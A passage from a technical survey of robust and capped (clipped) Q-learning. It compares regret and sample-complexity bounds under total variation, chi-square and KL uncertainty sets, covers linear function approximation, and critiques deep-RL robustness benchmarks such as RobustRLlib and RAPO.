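With a fixed cap, the agent does not need to know what happens in the worst state, even though the clipped objective also describes an adversary who can send it there. This is why the objective does not contradict the hardness result. In the hard example with a cap of 1.5, the good state is worth 1 at the last step, 2 at the second and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 at the first. None of these values depends on the bad state, so every policy has zero clipped regret from the start state, whatever it does in the bad state.

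The agent cannot learn the penalty λ = c − V_min that the cap implies. At the second step, the clipped value of the bad state is 0.9 with the better action and 0.1 with the worse one. The penalty for moving probability at the first step is therefore 0.6 or 1.4, respectively. In both cases the adversary moves all the probability to the bad state, where the value plus the penalty is 1.5. The higher penalty exactly offsets the worse action's lower value, so the objective does not favor either action.

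If the designer fixes λ and lets the cap follow V_min, the difficulty returns. With λ = 0.6, the start state is worth 2.14 if the agent takes the better action in the bad state and 1.66 if it takes the worse one. The agent still cannot tell the actions apart, so in one version it loses at least 0.24 per episode. The proof for a fixed cap fails here because an error in V_min at a state the agent never visits changes the target everywhere.

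He, Liu and colleagues, in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), analyse penalties of this kind. They assume a finite visitation ratio C_vr, which limits how much more often the agent may visit a state under the worst-case kernel than under P0. In the hard example this ratio is infinite. For a total variation penalty, the part of their bound that grows with K is

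√( C_vr × H⁴S²AK )

and they prove that some problems force every algorithm to have regret on the order of √(C_vr K). The fixed cap needs no such ratio, but in exchange the designer gives up control over the penalty.

The policy in unvisited states also stays untrained. In the hard example, both entries for the bad state keep their initial value of 3, so the agent picks between them arbitrarily. If the dynamics change and the agent ends up there, low clipped regret does not help it choose. A V_min read from this table also can't support a guarantee, because the entries for unvisited states are only initial guesses.

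### Chi-square and KL sets

Adversaries limited by a chi-square or KL budget cannot introduce new outcomes, so the hard example of Lu and colleagues does not apply to them. Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, claim that an agent can learn against either adversary without assuming a zero minimal value or a finite visitation ratio. Their method resembles that of Lu and colleagues, with bonuses suited to each set. For a chi-square budget σ, they state upper and lower bounds of the same order:

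√( H⁴(1 + σ)SAK )

The upper bound appears too strong for large budgets. Suppose an episode has 62 steps and starts in a bad state that earns nothing. At each of the first 60 steps, the agent moves with probability ½ to a good state, where it stays and earns 1 per step. If it is still in the bad state at step 61, one action leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent does not know which.

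A chi-square ball of radius 1 around a fair coin contains a coin that always lands on tails. The worst-case kernel therefore keeps the agent in the bad state until step 61, where the better action has a worst-case value of 0.6 and the other has a value of zero. In training, the agent is still in the bad state at step 61 in only about one of every 10¹⁸ episodes. After 10¹⁷ episodes it has most likely never tried either action, so its expected regret in one of the two versions is nearly 3 × 10¹⁶. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the stated bound is about 3 × 10¹², and the gap grows exponentially with episode length.

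The lower bound of He and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since it grows with the visitation ratio, which is about 10¹⁸ in this example. The conflict disappears for budgets below about 1/H, because the adversary can force only events that are already fairly common in training. The claim that no coverage condition is necessary may therefore hold for small budgets but not for all.

For KL sets, Ghosh and colleagues assume that every nominal probability that is not zero exceeds some P_min. Their upper bound is

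√( H⁴ exp(2H²) SAK / (P_min σ²) )

They describe it as matching their lower bound except in its dependence on H. For H = 10, however, the exponential contributes a factor of about 10⁴³ to the regret. They also state the lower bound inconsistently. Its denominator has 1 − P_min in the theorem but P_min in the comparison tables of both the paper and its extended version, *ORVIT* (2025). For P_min = 0.01, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 10.

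Ghosh and colleagues call the earlier bounds of He and colleagues largely suboptimal. For KL sets, which bound is smaller depends on the visitation ratio C_vr. With H = 10, S = 20 and P_min = 0.01, the bound of Ghosh and colleagues is smaller only if C_vr exceeds about 10⁸³.

| Objective | Condition | Upper bound on regret, leading term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, Jin and colleagues | None | √(H⁴SAK) | √(H³SAK) |
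| Fixed cap c (sketch) | c set in advance | c√(H³SAK) | Not established |
| TV ball, Lu and colleagues | Smallest robust value is zero | √(min{H, 1/σ}H²SAK) | σHK without the condition |
| TV penalty, He and colleagues | Finite C_vr | √(C_vr H⁴S²AK) | √(C_vr K) |
| Chi-square ball, Ghosh and colleagues | None claimed | √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK) | Same order |
| KL ball, Ghosh and colleagues | P_min > 0 | √(H⁴ exp(2H²)SAK/(P_min σ²)) | √(H⁴SAK/((1 − P_min)σ²)) |

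Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on a gambling problem with 20 states and on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with slippery ice. They used episodes of 40 and 80 steps, a chi-square budget of 0.05 and a KL budget of 0.1, and averaged over ten runs. Their agents had lower robust regret than the method of He and colleagues and than UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm with no robustness. They report that every method's regret, including UCB-VI's, grew more slowly than the number of episodes. If the best ordinary policy had a clearly lower worst-case value than the best robust one, UCB-VI's regret would eventually grow linearly. Either the two policies have similar worst-case values in these problems, or 2,000 episodes were too few to show the difference.

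### From low regret to a deployed policy

Regret measures a whole sequence of policies, but a designer has to deploy one. The usual solution is to draw one of the K policies at random rather than use the last one, since total regret can be small even if the final episode is bad. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) shows that the expected shortfall of the drawn policy is Regret(K)/K, and uses Markov's inequality to bound the chance of a much larger shortfall. If regret after a million episodes is 50,000, the average shortfall is 0.05, and the drawn policy is within 0.5 of the best with probability at least 90 per cent.

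The simpler version of optimistic Q-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes to reach an average shortfall of ε. The sketch for the clipped version, with cap c, gives c²H³SA/ε². With H = 10, 1,000 state-action pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰ episodes without the cap and 4 × 10⁸ with a cap of 2, though the two counts are for different objectives.

The objective determines what low regret implies about performance after deployment. Low nominal regret means the policy does well if the dynamics don't change. Low robust regret means its worst-case value over the set of kernels is close to the best possible. Low clipped regret means its clipped value is close to the best possible, and the deployment guarantee converts that value into a minimum return for a shift of a given size.

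That guarantee requires V_min, which the agent may not know. If rewards are never negative, V_min is at least zero, so the designer can use c in place of c − V_min. In an episode of H steps with a shift of at most σ at every transition, the return is then at least the clipped value minus (H − 1)σc. In the hard example with c = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, this lower bound is 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, whatever the agent does in the bad state. If the agent takes the worse action there, the true worst-case return is 2.71.

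This minimum accounts for a policy that behaves badly in unfamiliar states, but it does not improve the policy. If the training environment allows resets, the designer can start some episodes in states that the agent would otherwise never reach. Optimistic Q-learning keeps its regret bound under these resets because the analysis of Zhang, Zheng and Xue allows an arbitrary start state in every episode. In the hard example, a few episodes that start in the bad state and reach the second step there would be enough to find the better action.

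## What function approximation does to the guarantees

The results so far apply when the agent stores a separate value for every state-action pair. A robot that steers by camera images has too many states for that, so its designer represents the Q-function with a parametric model, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Each update then also changes the values of other states. After each time it applies the clipped operator, the agent fits the model to the result, so a convergence proof has to cover the operator and the fitting step together.

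### Fitting can undo the contraction

The clipped operator contracts in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two tables by the largest difference in any entry. Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared error and can increase that largest difference.

Suppose "go" takes the agent from state 1 to state 2, where "stay" keeps it there, and both actions have zero reward. A third action, "return", takes the agent from state 2 back to state 1 with reward −1. The data-collecting policy chooses "return" half the time in state 2, so "go" and "stay" are equally common in the data. The model uses a single weight w to estimate the value of "go" as w and of "stay" as 2w, and a separate weight for "return". The optimal value of both "go" and "stay" is zero, which the model represents exactly with w = 0.

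If w starts positive and γ = 0.9, both targets are 1.8w, because both moves lead to a state that the model values at 2w. For two equal targets t, the least-squares weight is (1 × t + 2 × t)/(1² + 2²) = 0.6t, so the new weight is 0.6 × 1.8w = 1.08w. The fit turns the targets (t, t) into the values (0.6t, 1.2t), which increases the largest entry by a factor of 1.2, and a discount factor of 0.9 does not offset that increase. The weight therefore grows without limit, and the correct weight of zero is an unstable fixed point. Chen and Maguluri's theorem on capped Q-learning in a table does not apply because it requires the expected update to contract.

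With a cap c, the new weight is 0.54 × min(2w, c). The weight stops growing once 2w exceeds c, and the model's two values settle at 0.54c and 1.08c. For c = 10 these are 5.4 and 10.8, although the true value of both moves is 0. The cap bounds the targets, but the agent converges to a wrong answer, which a designer is less likely to notice than weights that grow without limit.

The trouble comes partly from the mix of data. If the agent only evaluates a fixed policy and collects its data by following that policy, the fit weights each state by how often the policy visits it. In the norm with those weights, averaging under P0, capping, and the least-squares fit don't enlarge the difference between two value functions, so evaluation with a fixed cap still converges. In the example, an agent that goes to state 2 and stays there would collect almost only "stay" data, and w would shrink by a tenth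 in every round.

A fixed-budget adversary breaks this argument, because the state distribution under its kernel differs from that of the data. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, note that several earlier analyses rely on "transition dominance". This condition requires the adversary's probability of each outcome, multiplied by the discount factor, to be below the nominal probability. It therefore fails whenever the adversary can introduce an outcome whose nominal probability is zero. The argument does not cover Q-learning even with a cap, since the maximum over next actions may select actions that are rare in the data.

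### Small errors between tied actions

When next-state values are capped at 6, two actions with sure outcomes worth 10 and 7 have the same target. With a fitted model, the agent then chooses whichever action has the more favourable error. Without the cap, the Q-values would differ by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and an error of 1 in each could not reverse their order. A model that slightly overvalues the second action in one state probably does so in similar states, so the agent may take the worse action in all of them. More data will not correct this if the model cannot fit the values any better.

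Near ties cause a similar problem. In the earlier choice between a risky and a safe action, a cap of 6.5 makes the agent prefer the safe one, but only by 0.15 (6 against 5.85). Errors of 0.08 in opposite directions are enough to reverse that preference. Breaking ties with a second, ordinary Q-function does not help. If the designer counts differences below 0.2 as ties to allow for the model's errors, the ordinary Q-function will pick the risky action.

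### What each target requires

With a fixed cap, the agent computes min(V(s′), c) for each observed next state and runs an ordinary regression.

A total variation ball needs a threshold for every state-action pair, so the agent trains a second model c(s,a). It chooses this model to maximise the average over the data of

min(V(s′), c(s,a)) − σ × (c(s,a) − V_min)

For a given threshold, one next state gives an unbiased estimate of this quantity. Errors in the threshold are fairly harmless. In the example with values 10, 4 and 0, probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and σ = 0.1, the correct threshold of 10 gives 5.2, while 9.99 gives 5.196 and 9 gives 4.8. Any threshold gives a value at or below the true worst case, so an error makes the agent too cautious.

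However, the threshold model must not be too flexible. If every state-action pair occurs only once in the data, as is usual with continuous states, a large network can memorise the data and set each threshold to the observed V(s′). This brings back the bias of the one-sample estimate and raises the average estimate from 5.2 to 5.58.

For a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball, the agent needs

max over θ of { −θ × log E_P0[exp(−V/θ)] − θ × budget }

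As in the tabular case, a single next state gives a biased estimate of the logarithm. With θ = 20, the first term in the example is 5.78, but even a two-sample estimate averages 6.00. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) draws several next states for each target from an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. A network predicts 1/θ from the state and, optionally, the action. The network is meant to avoid solving for θ at every step, but the algorithm still corrects the prediction by bisection to meet the budget.

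The agent cannot take the lowest of m sampled values, because putting all the probability on one of m equally likely samples uses a KL budget of log m. For eight samples that is 2.08, about a hundred times the budget of 0.021 that corresponds to θ = 20.

### Linear models of the dynamics

The two-state example fails because its targets are equal, while the model can only produce values in the ratio 1 to 2. A linear Markov decision process rules out such a mismatch by assumption. Each state-action pair has d known features φ_i(s,a), which are non-negative and sum to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the transition kernel is a mixture of d unknown distributions μ_i, called factors:

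P0(s′|s,a) = Σ over i of φ_i(s,a) × μ_i(s′)

For any value function V, the clipped expectation is then linear in the features:

E_P0[min(V, c)] = Σ over i of φ_i(s,a) × E_μi[min(V, c)]

Regressing capped next-state values on the features therefore gives sampling error but no approximation error, whatever V is. In an episodic problem, least-squares value iteration runs H such regressions, working backwards from the last step, and does not need a contraction.

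The robot's paths fit this form with three factors. Dry rock always leads to an early delivery, icy rock leads to a fall with probability 0.1, and the inland track always leads to a late delivery. The ledge is 90% dry rock and 10% icy rock, so the robot falls with probability 0.01, as before. With a cap of 0.9, the factors have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.9. The capped value of any path is the average of these values, weighted by the path's share of each factor. For the ledge, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891 before discounting.

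A d-rectangular uncertainty set puts a separate ball around each factor, as in the r-rectangular sets described earlier. If only icy rock can change, the designer can give it a total variation radius of 0.9 and the other factors a radius of zero. In the worst case, icy rock then always causes a fall, which raises the chance of a slip on the ledge to 0.1. The worst-case values are 0.810 for the ledge and 0.855 for the inland path, so the robot goes inland, whereas it took the ledge when both paths had a radius of 0.09. The factors make it easy to specify which parts of the dynamics are unreliable, but the designer still has to know which parts those are.

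### Learning online with linear features

Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, developed DR-LSVI-UCB for d-rectangular total variation balls. The agent explores the training environment and, before each episode, works backwards through the steps:

1. For a candidate threshold c, it regresses min(V(s′), c) on the features. Coefficient i estimates E_μi[min(V, c)].
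2. For each factor, it picks the threshold that maximises this coefficient minus σc.
3. It combines the results into a Q-function and adds a bonus that is larger for factors with little data.

It then acts greedily for one episode. Step 2 assumes V_min = 0, which Liu and Xu guarantee with a fail state that gives zero reward and that the agent cannot leave. They show that any linear model can include such a state with one extra feature. But if the fail state is artificial, the adversary will send the agent there, which is the same drawback described for tabular regret.

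Because each factor has its own threshold, the agent runs d separate regressions at each step, and the standard argument for bounding their combined error fails. For the general linear case, Liu and Xu therefore add an assumption. Under every policy and at every step, the average of the matrix φφᵀ must have no eigenvalue below some α > 0. The average robust shortfall over K episodes is then at most on the order of

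dH² / (α√K)

up to logarithmic factors. Since α cannot exceed 1/d, the best case is d²H²/√K, which is √d worse than the bound for the corresponding non-robust algorithm. With d = H = 10, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁰ episodes, ignoring constants.

The eigenvalue assumption is very strong. A robot that always walks inland never produces data about rock, so α is zero for that policy and the bound is infinite. If every policy did cover all the features, the agent would hardly need an exploration bonus. Liu and Xu prove a separate bound of √(H⁴S³A³/K) for tables, where the assumption also fails.

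Liu and Xu chose total variation because its formula stays linear in the capped values. With a KL ball, the agent has to regress exp(−V/θ) on the features and then take a logarithm. The expectation can be as small as exp(−H/θ), where the logarithm has a slope of exp(H/θ), so for H = 10 and θ = 1 a regression error can be multiplied by up to 22,000. They argue that the amplified errors can compound to a factor of order exp(H²) when the agent learns online. A fixed cap avoids both this amplification and the d threshold searches.

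In a simulated problem with five states and three steps, DR-LSVI-UCB earned less reward than its non-robust counterpart under small shifts and more under moderate and large ones. Liu and Xu let the adversary change one factor at the first step only, and the test shifts also altered the first transition. A designer would rarely know so precisely where a shift will occur.

Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, address another difficulty. When actions are continuous or high-dimensional, finding the greedy action is itself a hard problem. Their algorithm, DR-RPO, adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which leads to policies of the form

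π(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s) × exp(k × Q(s,a))

where a larger k means a weaker penalty. They treat both a total variation ball and a total variation penalty around each factor, and state an average shortfall of order d²H²/√K, the same as the best case for DR-LSVI-UCB.

The reference policy also affects how the new policy chooses between tied actions. Suppose the reference policy picks the first of two tied actions 90 per cent of the time, k is 1, and the model overvalues the second by 0.1. The new policy still picks the first action 89 per cent of the time, whereas a greedy agent would always pick the second. Staying close to the reference policy helps only if that policy is sensible under the changed dynamics. One that favours the ledge would make the robot more likely to return to it.

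### Learning offline with linear features

Tang and colleagues learn from K recorded episodes and use a penalty λ instead of a budget. For total variation, their algorithm R2PVI runs one regression per step on next-step values capped at V_min + λ. It then subtracts a penalty for scarce data and sets any negative value to zero. If the data hardly cover some factor, states that depend on it may end up with a value of zero. V_min is then zero, so the cap falls to λ everywhere and the agent becomes more cautious than the designer intended, even in well-covered states.

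With total variation, the learned policy's shortfall is at most on the order of

d²H² / √(qK)

where q measures how well the data cover the features that the optimal robust policy would meet. The coverage has to hold under every kernel whose factors are within V_max/λ of the nominal ones, where V_max is the highest optimal value at the next step. For total variation, this limit is weaker than it looks. The distance never exceeds 1, so the limit excludes some kernels only if λ is larger than V_max, and a cap of V_min + λ then has no effect. Whenever the cap matters, the data must therefore cover the optimal policy's features under every kernel of the linear form.

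Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same coverage term and describe R2PVI as near-optimal. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order dH for total variation and by more for the other penalties. Earlier methods for fixed total variation budgets have slightly better rates, dH²/√K or d^1.5 H²/√K, under their own coverage assumptions, so the advantage of the cap here is computational.

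| Method | Adversary | Data | Main assumption beyond linear dynamics | Shortfall, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xu | TV ball | Own episodes | Fail state; every policy covers all features | dH²/(α√K) |
| Tang and colleagues | TV penalty | Recorded episodes | Coverage q | d²H²/√(qK) |
| Tang and colleagues | Chi-square penalty | Recorded episodes | Coverage q | d²H²(1 + H/λ)/√(qK) |
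| Tang and colleagues | KL penalty | Recorded episodes | Coverage q | √λ exp(H/λ) d²H^1.5/√(qK) |

For H = 10, the exponential in the last row is 2.7 when λ = 10 and about 22,000 when λ = 1. Going by these bounds, a strong KL adversary is much harder to learn against than a low cap.

### A single trajectory without linear dynamics

Mandal and colleagues drop the assumption that the dynamics are linear. Their agent fits a linear Q-function to a single continuing trajectory collected by a fixed policy. The current version of the paper covers chi-square balls, while an earlier version covered total variation sets.

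The worst-case mean over a chi-square ball involves the square root of an expectation, which a single next state cannot estimate without bias. Mandal and colleagues use the fact that √z is the minimum of z/(2u) + u/2 over u > 0. For a budget σ, the worst-case mean becomes

max over m and u > 0 of { m − ½√(1 + σ) × ( E_P0[max(m − V, 0)²]/u + u ) }

For given m and u, a single sampled next state now gives an unbiased estimate. In the example with values 10, 4 and 0 and a budget of 0.04, the maximum is 5.39, at m = 26.4 and u = 20.6. The agent learns m and u as functions of the features. It keeps u above a small floor because the gradients contain 1/u². The floor makes the computed value slightly too low.

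The algorithm works in blocks, each with a frozen copy of the Q-function, called a target network. In each block, the agent first learns m and u for the frozen values, then regresses the resulting targets on the features. The fitted Q-function becomes the next frozen copy. Each block thus approximates one application of the exact robust operator, which is a contraction. If the approximation is off by at most e in any entry, the errors of successive blocks add up to at most e/(1 − γ). The proof holds for every γ below 1 and does not require the fitted update to contract.

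Part of e comes from sampling and shrinks as the blocks get longer. Another part remains because the model cannot represent the targets, m or u exactly. For the Q-function, Mandal and colleagues measure this remaining error with E_Q, the largest error from fitting and clipping the exact update of any Q-function in the model. They point out that E_Q can be positive even if the model can represent the optimal Q-function.

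The transitions in the two-state example are deterministic, so the chi-square adversary cannot change them, and w = 0 is exactly right. But when state 2 has an estimated value of 10, the targets for "go" and "stay" are both 9, while the fitted values are 5.4 and 10.8. The error for "go" is 3.6, so the bound on the final error is at least 3.6/0.1 = 36. No value in this problem can exceed 10 in size, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The frozen copy does not stop the agent from settling on the wrong values.

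If the approximation errors are small enough, the agent reaches an error of ε after on the order of 1/ε⁶ transitions, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. With a fixed cap in place of the chi-square ball, the agent could skip the first part of each block, because min(V(s′), c) does not depend on m or u. Adapting the proof to this case suggests on the order of 1/ε² transitions, before accounting for the misfit of the Q-function, but Mandal and colleagues do not prove this.

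The algorithm also clips the fitted Q-values to the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ). Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the true values already fall in this range, and clipping bounds the targets without changing the solution. A robustness cap would change the solution, but here the robustness comes from the chi-square ball.

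## Experiments with neural networks under shifted dynamics

The convergence proofs for linear models need strong assumptions, and none covers a deep network whose features change as it learns. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a cap helps such a network after the dynamics change.

### The usual test

Researchers usually train an agent in a physics simulator at its standard settings, freeze the policy, and run it with one setting changed. Kim and Sreenath scaled the mass of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its standard value in steps of 0.1, and did the same for inertia, friction and motor torque. They plotted the average return against the scale. A robust policy should have a flatter curve than an ordinary one, without a much lower peak.

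Returns have different units in different tasks, so a comparison across tasks needs a common scale. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, use

score = 100 × (return − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min is usually the return of a random policy and R_max that of an expert or a well-trained agent. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, these are −20 and 3,234, so a return of 2,000 scores 62.

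The theory of the cap fits tests of this kind poorly. Most of the simulated robots are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If gravity rises by one per cent, the next state changes slightly, so the old and new distributions do not overlap and the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. At σ = 1, the deployment guarantee for a cap is no more than the current reward followed by the reward of the lowest-valued state at every later step. A capped policy may well still perform well with one per cent more gravity, but the guarantee cannot explain why.

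The cap also can't discourage gambles in a deterministic simulator, because every outcome is certain. In the earlier example, it made the agent prefer a sure outcome to a risky one. Here, if all the available next states are worth more than c, the agent compares only immediate rewards. It is not obvious that becoming short-sighted whenever things are going well makes an agent any safer.

An unreliable motor matches the theory better. Mandal and colleagues tested their chi-square method on Pendulum, where the agent must swing up a pendulum and balance it. During training, the motor reversed the agent's command with probability 0.10 at each step. The uncertainty set covered reversal probabilities up to 0.25, a shift of at most 0.15 from training. They compared each robust agent with a matched ordinary one over ten seeds (independent training runs with different random numbers) and tested both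 on the same 100 random episodes.

The two kinds of agent earned similar returns when the motor reversed 0 or 5 per cent of commands. The robust agents' advantage grew as the reversal rate rose from 10 per cent, the rate used in training, to 25 per cent, where it reached 129 points of return (95 per cent confidence interval 95 to 164). A second way of representing the adversary's variables gave an advantage of 125 points. This pattern is good evidence that the robust target worked as intended, although the code used evolving neural features and other additions that the convergence theorem does not cover.

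### Caps in deep Q-learning

According to its published summary, *Clipped Q-Learning* includes experiments in which adding clipping to a deep Q-learning method "can improve robustness" when the test environment changes. The summary omits the tasks, thresholds, shifts, baselines, seeds and scores, so readers cannot use it to check the size of the effect. It also leaves out whether the researchers chose the thresholds in the training environment or in the shifted ones. "Can improve" is a weak claim because it would be true if one threshold helped on one task.

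Clipping can also help a deep Q-network when nothing changes after training. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ordinary training with three kinds of clipping:

- Hard clipping limits each value target to bounds derived from the previous Q-function.
- Soft clipping leaves the target alone but adds a term to the loss when a value is outside the bounds.
- Smoothed clipping averages the clipped and unclipped values, with more weight on the clipped one when the violation is larger.

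In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, clipping made training faster and more stable without any adversary or shift in dynamics. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that clipping at valid bounds does not change the optimal values, so any gain must come from better learning.

### RobustRLlib

Chen and co-authors tested 20 algorithms, 6 standard and 14 robust, under 220 changes to tasks in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They ran each algorithm with five seeds and 20 test episodes per change. Half of the changes applied to agents that learn online and half to agents that learn from fixed datasets. The researchers sorted the changes into four levels, from Q1 (mildest) to Q4 (most severe). For the walking and hopping robots, Q1 scales gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and Q4 by 0.6 or 1.4.

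The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at Q1 and 5.1 points more at Q4. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew, and robust training helped least when the changes were largest.

Some of the advantage at Q1 comes from differences in training conditions. One of the robust methods, DR-SAC, uses domain randomisation, which means training in simulators with randomly varied physics. For the walking and hopping robots, it varies gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1, exactly the Q1 range. At Q1, a standard agent therefore faces physics outside its training range, but DR-SAC does not.

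The choice of base learner matters even more. Most robust methods extend an existing algorithm, and some of those algorithms perform better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each type of method, one over its own base learner and one over the average of all six standard algorithms.

| Type of robust method | Gain over own base learner (95% interval) | Gain over standard average |
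|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, perturbed simulator | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The last row has the highest gain over the standard average, but all three of its methods build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates values without querying actions missing from the data. IQL alone beats the standard average by 7.3 points. The robust additions account for the remaining 2.5 points, and the interval for that figure includes zero. The standard average is also an imperfect baseline because it mixes two online algorithms with four offline ones that were tested on partly different tasks.

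Even a comparison with the base learner can mislead. Two of the three methods in the first row are versions of ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations. They were trained for about five million steps, while their base learner, PPO, was trained for two million. The researchers kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. One of the two versions also uses a memory of the last 100 steps, so it may detect a change during an episode and adjust to it.

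When Chen and colleagues tested one type of change at a time on Hopper, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while the ATLA version with memory did best under false observations and disturbed actions. Methods did not always do best under the changes they were designed to handle. Combinations of changes were much harder, and the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores.

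A policy can also earn high returns while behaving unsafely. In a test where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomisation matched the 99.6 per cent success rate of SPiDR, a method with an explicit safety constraint. But SPiDR kept 84 per cent of its episodes within the limit on joint strain, while domain randomisation kept none. To support a claim that capped policies make safer decisions, an experiment would need to measure safety in a similar way, as well as returns.

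None of the 20 algorithms puts a fixed cap on the next-state value. Two of the standard ones clip in other ways. SAC takes the smaller of two value estimates, and PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy.

### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

Of the methods in the benchmark, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI; Panaganti et al., 2022) is the closest to a cap. It learns from a fixed dataset and replaces the ordinary target with the worst case over a total variation ball. By the fixed-budget formula, this is equivalent to capping the value at a level fitted from the data and subtracting a term for the adversary's budget. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning* (Panaganti et al., 2024) replaces the budget with a penalty. When such a method uses total variation, its target is a capped value by the clipping identity.

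In a deterministic simulator, the adversary in RFQI's exact target moves a share σ of the probability from the only possible next state to the worst state. This gives the contamination target, which mainly shortens the agent's horizon. Chen and colleagues set σ to 0.5 on Hopper with γ = 0.99. If V_min is constant, the effective discount factor is 0.495, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 2. On the tasks where they set σ to 0.3, it falls to about 3. RFQI's networks only approximate this update, but a Hopper agent with so short a horizon would have trouble accounting for a fall that takes many steps to develop.

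The benchmark cannot show how much the robust target contributes to RFQI's results. The library has no matched base learner for RFQI, so the researchers left RFQI out of the first column of gains. They also reported results from RFQI's most successful saved policy, but from the final saved policy for other methods.

### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, has more informative controls. It builds on PPO, which improves a policy from the agent's own recent episodes, and adds pessimism in two places. Each round has four steps:

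1. The agent collects episodes in the nominal simulator.
2. For each transition, it computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) target described earlier, using next states from several simulators.
3. PPO updates the policy and the value estimates with these targets.
4. The agent gives more weight to the simulators in which its current policy seems to do badly.

The second step needs several simulators because each is deterministic. A single simulator would produce only one next state, leaving a KL adversary nothing to reweight.

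In the fourth step, the weight of simulator k is proportional to its original weight times exp(−β × h_k), where h_k is the average estimated value of the next states it produces. Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and have h_k values of 10, 8 and 4. With β = 0.2, their weights become 0.17, 0.26 and 0.57, so the agent draws more than half of its samples from the hardest simulator. The agent sets β by bisection to keep the weights within a second KL budget, which is 0.127 in this example.

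On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, RARL (whose adversary pushes the robot) and EPOpt (which trains on the worst episodes). With five seeds each, RAPO performed similarly to PPO for scales between 0.8 and 1.2 and beat all four methods outside that range. The friction test was informative only below the standard value, because raising friction above it made no difference to the robot.

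Ordinary PPO is a weak baseline here because it never learns from the altered simulators that supply RAPO's targets. The ablations give a fairer comparison. One version keeps the KL target but leaves the simulators' weights at their initial values. Another removes both the KL target and the reweighting, which leaves ordinary PPO trained on the same mixture of simulators. This second version lost the most return under large changes, which suggests that the KL target itself helps.

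A third version replaces the network that predicts how strongly to weight low values with a limited number of root-finding steps. It was less robust than full RAPO, but this result is harder to interpret because the version still had a KL target. Its lower robustness may be due more to a less accurate calculation than to the loss of an adversary.

In the second task, a quadrotor carried a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The shifted test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of the random forces.

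| Method | Tracking error, normal (cm) | Tracking error, shifted (cm) | Crashes, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |

The errors exclude flights that crashed, which probably makes the other methods look better than they are. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath say that the rates come from 20 flights, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 flights, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

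### Better learning as a rival explanation

On Walker2d, RAPO sometimes beat PPO even at the standard settings. RAPO must have learned better there, rather than benefited from protection against a shift, because no robust policy can beat the best ordinary policy in the training environment. Kim and Sreenath suggest that its targets made the updates steadier. A policy that has learned better will often score higher in a shifted environment too, whether or not it was trained for robustness.

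The same problem is more serious for a cap on Q-learning, because the maximum in the target produces overestimates and a cap removes some of them. In the earlier example, where two actions are both worth 5, the larger estimate is 6 three times in four and 4 otherwise. A cap of 5.5 turns each 6 into 5.5 and reduces the average error from 0.5 to 0.125. But if 5 is the highest value of any state, the cap is above every true value, so the implied adversary does nothing.

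This side effect may be large. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the success of modern reinforcement learning to direct or indirect ways of reducing overestimation. Reducing it could matter especially under a shift, which takes the agent into states that it rarely visited in training. Overestimates persist longest in such states because the agent has had few chances to correct them. A cap could help there by removing overestimates, even if the new dynamics do not resemble the adversary's.

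A cap can also keep a network's values from growing without limit, as it did in the two-state linear example. Comparing a capped agent with an uncapped one whose values have diverged would make the cap look very robust.

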